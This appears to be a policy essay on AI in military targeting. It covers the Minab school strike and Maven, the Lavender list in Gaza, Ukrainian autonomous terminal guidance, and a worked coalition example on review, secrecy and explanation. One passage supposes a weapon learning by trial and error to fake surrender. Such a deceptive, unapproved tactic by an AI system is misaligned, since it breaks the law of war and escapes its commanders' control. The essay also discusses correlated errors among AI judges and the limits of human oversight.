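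Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that institutional choices are responsible. In Afghanistan, an American strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015, and a strike in 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after Americans misidentified their target. Crootof is right that armed forces can make terrible mistakes without software like Maven. But using Maven at this scale while cutting the staff who check targets was also an institutional choice, so blaming the Pentagon does not rule out AI as a contributing factor.

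The official findings might settle some of this. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, lawmakers demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth's advisers later told staff that the nearly finished report would stay private at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, and no newer findings appear to have come out by early December.

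Even a model's supplier may not know whether or how it was used in a strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time of the Minab strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it.

### Target lists in Gaza

The Minab case involved a building on an old list. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used software to produce new lists, of people as well as buildings. Habsora, introduced earlier, nominates buildings and other sites. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, described another system, Lavender.

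By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point it had marked up to 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90 percent were correct, and approved the list for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

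One officer said that reviewing each target took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the article, officers did not have to examine why the system had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. If this is accurate, a human formally approved each target but exercised almost no judgement, and the army relied on the list's average accuracy instead of a reason to attack each particular person.

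The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said that the system in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli orders.

Calling the software a database does not settle whether it ranked people, because a database can combine phone records and contacts into a score. The claim about independent checks directly contradicts the officers. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many they rejected could resolve the disagreement, but Israel has not published them. The six officers' agreement is significant evidence of what happened in their units, but they were anonymous and may not have seen how the rest of the army worked.

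Neither account describes what allies received from these systems, so the case is little help on interoperability.

### Ukrainian drones under jamming

Jamming has been the main reason for using autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video and sending commands by radio. Russian jammers often cut that link in the last few hundred metres of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

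Ukrainian companies make guidance modules that let a drone finish its attack autonomously. The pilot finds and selects a vehicle on the video, and the software tracks its image and steers towards it, even if the link to the pilot fails. Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS in 2025 that this autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and skilled units may have received the modules first. Still, the mechanism is simple and the difference is large, so much of the improvement is probably real.

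The pilot chose the target, so hardly needs an explanation from the software. The pilot has good control until selecting the target, but may then lose it. If a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle after the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack. But the time without a link usually lasts seconds, compared with two hours for the anti-radar munition in earlier sections, so less can change. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous.

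Letting the drone choose its own target is much harder. Matviyuk, one of the Ukrainian drone makers Air Force Times interviewed, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The companies also considered the risk of collateral damage too high. Their caution is more persuasive than the same objection would be from a campaign group, because they have a strong interest in destroying more Russian equipment. But their caution applies to current products and camouflaged targets, and better recognition software could change their minds.

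### Secrecy, selection and missing comparisons

The best-documented of these cases is more than 20 years old, and much about it is still secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and Central Command took 20 months to release a summary about the F/A-18. So much is known about the Tornado incident because Britain held an independent inquiry. Iran cannot hold an equivalent inquiry into Minab, because the data that would show why American officers chose the school are in Washington. Basic facts about how well these systems perform in battle remain hidden, as *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses.

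Most cases that become public are disasters. The chapter on human operators in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, covers the Patriot incidents and three airliners that such systems shot down. We can learn from accidents how control fails, but not how often. If an analyst notices that a proposed target is a school and removes it from the list, there is usually no news report. An army could collect such cases from its own records, and they would be the best evidence that human control works.

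Publicity also affects which causes people look for. GZERO Media notes that AI attracts blame even where there is no evidence that anyone used it. Officials can have the opposite incentive and blame an old database or a junior analyst instead of an expensive program they plan to keep.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison between targeting with and without Maven. To find out whether Maven made American targeting more or less accurate, researchers would need to know how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, and how many mistakes the same staff would have made with the same intelligence but without the software. Comparing Iran with Afghanistan would not answer this, because the enemy, weapons and rules were different. The Pentagon could get closer to an answer by giving two teams the same old target files, including some known errors, and letting only one team use Maven.

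That experiment would need to count mistakes per day as well as per target. If 1 percent of targets are wrong, a force that strikes 100 a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. Software that halved the error rate but increased strikes tenfold would lead to five times as many mistaken strikes each day.

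## Where the requirements conflict: a worked coalition example

Explanation, human review and cooperation with allies all take staff time or reveal secrets, so an army that wants more of one may have to accept less of another. The example in this section uses invented numbers to illustrate how much less. Different numbers could change which conflict matters most.

### One search and two reviewers

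Nation A's drones film 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, all rocket launchers. A's model flags 95 of the launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects. It wrongly flags only 2 percent of the other objects, but launchers are so rare that only 32 percent of the 293 alerts are correct.

A reviewer from nation A then checks every alert, removing 80 percent of the false ones and mistakenly dropping 5 percent of the true ones. A second reviewer, from nation B, checks the remaining alerts. If B's reviewer sees the footage, is equally skilled and makes mistakes independently of A's reviewer, they remove 80 percent of the remaining false alerts and 5 percent of the remaining true ones. But if A keeps the footage secret and sends only a map marker and a score, B's reviewer removes 10 percent of the remaining false alerts and none of the true ones.

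| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| After A's review | 90 | 40 | 70% |
| After B's review, with the footage | 86 | 8 | 92% |
| After B's review, without the footage | 90 | 36 | 72% |

At two minutes per alert, A's review takes 586 minutes of work and B's takes another 260. With the footage, B's reviewer removes one false alert for every eight minutes of work. Without it, removing one takes more than an hour, yet the record of B's approval looks the same. Approval without the footage is the nominal control described earlier, which *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight".

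Expecting reviewers to remove 80 percent of false alerts may be optimistic even when they have the footage. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They cleared 193 of 394 false alarms, or 49 percent, and wrongly dismissed 13 of 316 correct findings, or 4 percent. Mammograms differ from drone footage, but these readers were specialists who could see the whole image.

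### Why the reviewers' mistakes may coincide

The 92 percent figure assumes that B's reviewer misses 20 percent of the false alerts that got past A's. In practice, those are probably the harder ones. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for a flaw escaping both the builder of a piece of software and its tester, which also works for two reviewers:

chance that both miss = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

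The covariance measures how much the two reviewers tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose a fifth of the false alerts are farm trailers under tarpaulins, and each reviewer misses 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Each still misses 20 percent overall (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05). But both miss the same 13 percent (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²), instead of the 4 percent expected from independent reviewers. About 26 false alerts then survive both reviews instead of eight, and only 77 percent of the final list is correct.

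People, like models, can make the same errors if they are trained on the same data, for example if both countries' analysts learn from one image library that contains no covered trailers. Ghanem cites a classic experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same software, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. He also points out that people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. The same presumably applies if B's reviewer reads A's verdict first.

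Adding a person may achieve nothing. Skitka's *Automation* compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in a NASA-funded flight simulation. The pairs followed wrong automated advice about as often as the students working alone, and neither an instruction to verify the advice nor the word "Verify" on the screen helped. Explaining automation bias to participants reduced the average from 3.84 to 2.59 errors out of a possible six. That is still a lot of errors, and the participants were students, not trained crews.

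Replacing B's reviewer with another AI model would save time but probably make the independence problem worse. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on judging how sentences relate to each other. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed on the main test, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Better models may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

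### Explanation against secrecy

A has good reasons to withhold its footage. An enemy who learns what A's sensors can detect can use that knowledge to hide other launchers. If the tip came from an informant, a leak could get that person killed. B also benefits from A's sources, so it has an interest in protecting them.

But B's officer has a duty to verify targets, and in the example can do almost nothing to fulfil it. Secrecy leaves 28 more false alerts on the list than an informed, independent review would, and some of those could be families' trucks.

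The United States, which would often be nation A, shares classified information with allies. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found that it does so over separate networks, not one integrated network. The Pentagon wants to label each piece of data to control who may open it, but the inspectors warned that this plan might not comply with existing rules on sharing with foreign partners. They also found that the Pentagon still needed standards for the labels.

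Getting permission to share can take longer than the review. Air University's *Converging Allies and Partner Data into the DAF Data Fabric* summarises a 2025 thesis by Costinel-Viorel Dobre, a Romanian air force major. Dobre blames overclassification and outdated sharing rules for delays of 24 to 48 hours in vital communications and responses to cyber incidents. One thesis is limited evidence, but a delay of even a few hours would make many alerts about mobile launchers useless.

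A could partly remedy this by sending a releasable summary with a blurred crop of the vehicle, the time of the sighting, the type of sensor and a note on whether a second source supports the label. If this let B's reviewer remove half of the remaining false alerts, while again dropping 5 percent of the true ones, about 81 percent of the final list would be correct.

The main drawback of the summaries is the staff time they require. If each summary took five minutes to write and clear, 130 of them would take 650 minutes, longer than A's whole review. Software could draft them faster, but someone would have to check that the drafts were accurate and did not reveal protected information. A also chooses what goes into the summary, so if A's analyst overlooked the trailer's tow bar, B's reviewer may never see it.

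### Review against speed

The case for speed is that a launcher may fire and drive away before anyone finishes checking it. The two reviewers together also discard about nine real launchers that the model had found, and any of those could fire on a city.

The case for review is also strong, because striking every alert would mean attacking 198 objects that are not lawful targets. A's reviewer prevents about 158 of those attacks, and B's could prevent another 32. Only an unusual emergency would justify skipping A's review, but B's review is harder to defend if the reviewer can't see the evidence.

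Some of this conflict is about staffing. Ten equally skilled reviewers working in parallel could finish A's review in about an hour, so an army that says it has no time for review may not have assigned enough people. More reviewers would not help when a missile is due to land in 40 seconds.

Allies can settle some of their disagreement before the fighting starts. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields helped to write, recommends setting limits on a system's use early in its life cycle. A and B might agree that A alone reviews alerts in open desert, both review alerts near houses, and a crew may fire at an incoming missile without review by either.

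If half the alerts are in the desert, this rule cuts B's work from 260 minutes to 130. But B would no longer catch the false alerts there, so about 24 would remain across the whole area instead of eight. The allies would be assuming that mistakes in the desert harm fewer people. That may be reasonable in an empty training range but not along a route used by herders, and it could become wrong overnight if refugees start crossing. Somebody therefore needs the authority to suspend the rule and up-to-date information about who is in the area.

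### Detail against workload

In two minutes, a reviewer can look at an image, a score and perhaps one other source. A fuller explanation might include earlier footage, similar vehicles from the training data and a test of which parts of the image affected the score. Difficult cases need this detail because the tow bar that identifies a trailer may be visible in only one frame. A reviewer who sees only a short summary relies on the person or system that wrote it to include such details.

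But full explanations take longer to review. Suppose they take six minutes each and raise the share of false alerts that A's reviewer removes from 80 to 90 percent. A's review would then take more than 29 hours instead of ten and remove about 20 more false alerts, which is roughly an hour of extra work for each. B's independent reviewer needed only eight minutes for each additional false alert removed, and would need about 19 even with the shared blind spots described above. A coalition with a few hours to spare would therefore do better to give a second reviewer adequate evidence than to give the first reviewer full explanations.

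Longer explanations may also lead people to accept answers without checking them, as they tended to do in the maze experiments when checking took too much effort. Urging reviewers to try harder is a poor solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI that writes software, argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait".

The obvious compromise is to show everyone the short version and keep the detail for selected alerts. If 60 alerts near houses got the full six minutes, A's review would take 826 minutes instead of 1,758. But if software selects only the alerts where the model's confidence is low, it will leave out the model's high-confidence mistakes. A random sample of the remaining alerts would catch some of those but add work.

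Armies should also compare how much human review different systems need, because systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.

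### One common standard against national discretion

At a conference in May, Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, described a hypothetical case in which two allies train models on their own images, with their own labelling conventions, and send a commander contradictory reports. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026) quotes him asking which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence?" Lynch wants agreed standards for how allies train and document models, how they mark AI-made intelligence and how much confidence is enough to act on. The German Marshall Fund warns that conflicting national standards could also split the transatlantic market for military technology into blocs.

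Uniform rules have drawbacks, though. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) divide military activity into 75 contexts and argue that the same principle should work differently in each. An underwater drone avoiding mines must give explanations that people can use at once, whereas satellite operators usually have hours or days to decide how to avoid a collision and can study a detailed audit. Countries also face different dangers, so one whose cities are within range of the launchers might accept a list that is 70 percent right, while one far from the fighting might insist on 92 percent. Each country also has its own legal duties and caveats.

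A common standard could also make B's review less useful if it led every ally to train its analysts with the same pictures and checklist. Allies need to understand each other's results, but they benefit from using different methods to reach them.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy leaves most of this open. It calls its six principles a "baseline" for allies and allows checks on explainability at "NATO and/or national level". Allies can also decide whether to use the tools NATO's AI review board produces. This respects national authority, but two countries can both comply without being able to compare their systems.

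The shared test set suggested earlier would be a partial remedy. Each ally could choose its own pass mark and training methods, and NATO's planned network of test centres could run the tests.

Allies should report the share of launchers found and the share of other objects wrongly flagged, so that each country can allow for how rare launchers are in its own area. On a test set of 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, 98 percent of A's alerts would be right, compared with 32 percent in the example.

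Shared tests are hard to maintain. Test images may reveal what an ally's sensors can do, and suppliers will tune their models to any images they have seen, so someone must keep part of the test set secret and replace it regularly. CSIS notes that no "master" data set can measure an AI's performance in general. A model that passes a test on summer farmland would still need another test for snow.

### Openness to partners against enemy deception

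B would learn most from A's model or a list of everything that fools it, but so would the enemy. Suppose the enemy learns from a leak that the model looks for long, hot vehicles under netting, and sets out 200 heated dummies that the model flags. Only 19 percent of A's 493 alerts are then right, and the first review takes more than 16 hours of work. Bombing a dummy in an empty field may harm nobody, but reviewers who spend their day on dummies have less time to notice that the model has flagged a farmer's truck.

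NATO's explainability principle requires AI to be only "appropriately" understandable, so one argument based on this danger is that the appropriate level for some weapons might be zero. On this view, an enemy can predict and trick a system that is easy to explain, and because explanations can leak, it may be safest never to produce them. If an opaque model is more accurate, replacing it with an interpretable one could also cause more mistaken strikes, though each mistake would be easier to understand afterwards.

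The argument is right that an army shouldn't publish how its targeting model works, but NATO's principle doesn't require publication. An army can explain a system to its own reviewers and trusted allies without telling the enemy. Refusing to study a model doesn't remove its weaknesses. The enemy may find them by watching what the army bombs, and a defence that relies on secrecy can fail badly once the enemy learns the secret. NATO's strategy recommends security audits to "stress-test" AI. The point about accuracy is valid when choosing between an opaque model and a simpler one, but it doesn't apply to explanations that engineers calculate afterwards from stored images, because these leave the model unchanged.

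A level of zero is hardest to defend for a weapon that learns on its own to deceive the enemy. The law of war permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys, but it forbids perfidy, such as faking a surrender and then killing the soldiers who come to accept it. A machine that learns tactics by trial and error might learn to fake a surrender because it works. Its commanders have to know which tricks it has learned, or restrict it to tricks they have approved, while keeping those tricks secret from the enemy.

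A could limit the risk by disclosing the model's weaknesses only to a small group of cleared specialists from each ally. Everyone else would get error rates by terrain and weather, and could practise with the model on old footage. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) favours this sort of training for AI that remains opaque, similar to the training of the dog handlers described earlier. But B's officer on duty would have to rely on a specialist who may say "don't trust this one" without being able to say why, and there might be too few specialists to cover every shift.

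### Records that serve several purposes

The three requirements overlap most in record-keeping. The records an investigator needs would also be useful to others if A and B added each reviewer's decision and what the strike actually hit. A commander could see whether reviewers ever reject anything, and B could check how often A's earlier alerts were right. Engineers could also see that the model keeps misidentifying covered trailers.

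Common records would also let the coalition test whether its two reviewers are independent. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses another party's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted separately. A and B could plant known false alerts among those B's reviewer checks, choosing them without regard to what A's reviewer finds difficult. With the blind spots described earlier, B's reviewer would miss 20 percent of the planted alerts but 65 percent of the false alerts that got past A's reviewer, a ratio of 3.25. If the reviewers were independent, the ratio would be about 1. The coalition would then know to change the training or use a different sensor instead of adding a third reviewer with the same blind spots.

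A common archive would, however, be a valuable target for spies, and A would still have to hold some images in a restricted section that B could open only for an agreed investigation. Reviewers who expect their notes to be used against them may also write as little as possible. For many strikes, nobody will ever establish what the bomb hit, so the record will often lack its most useful information.
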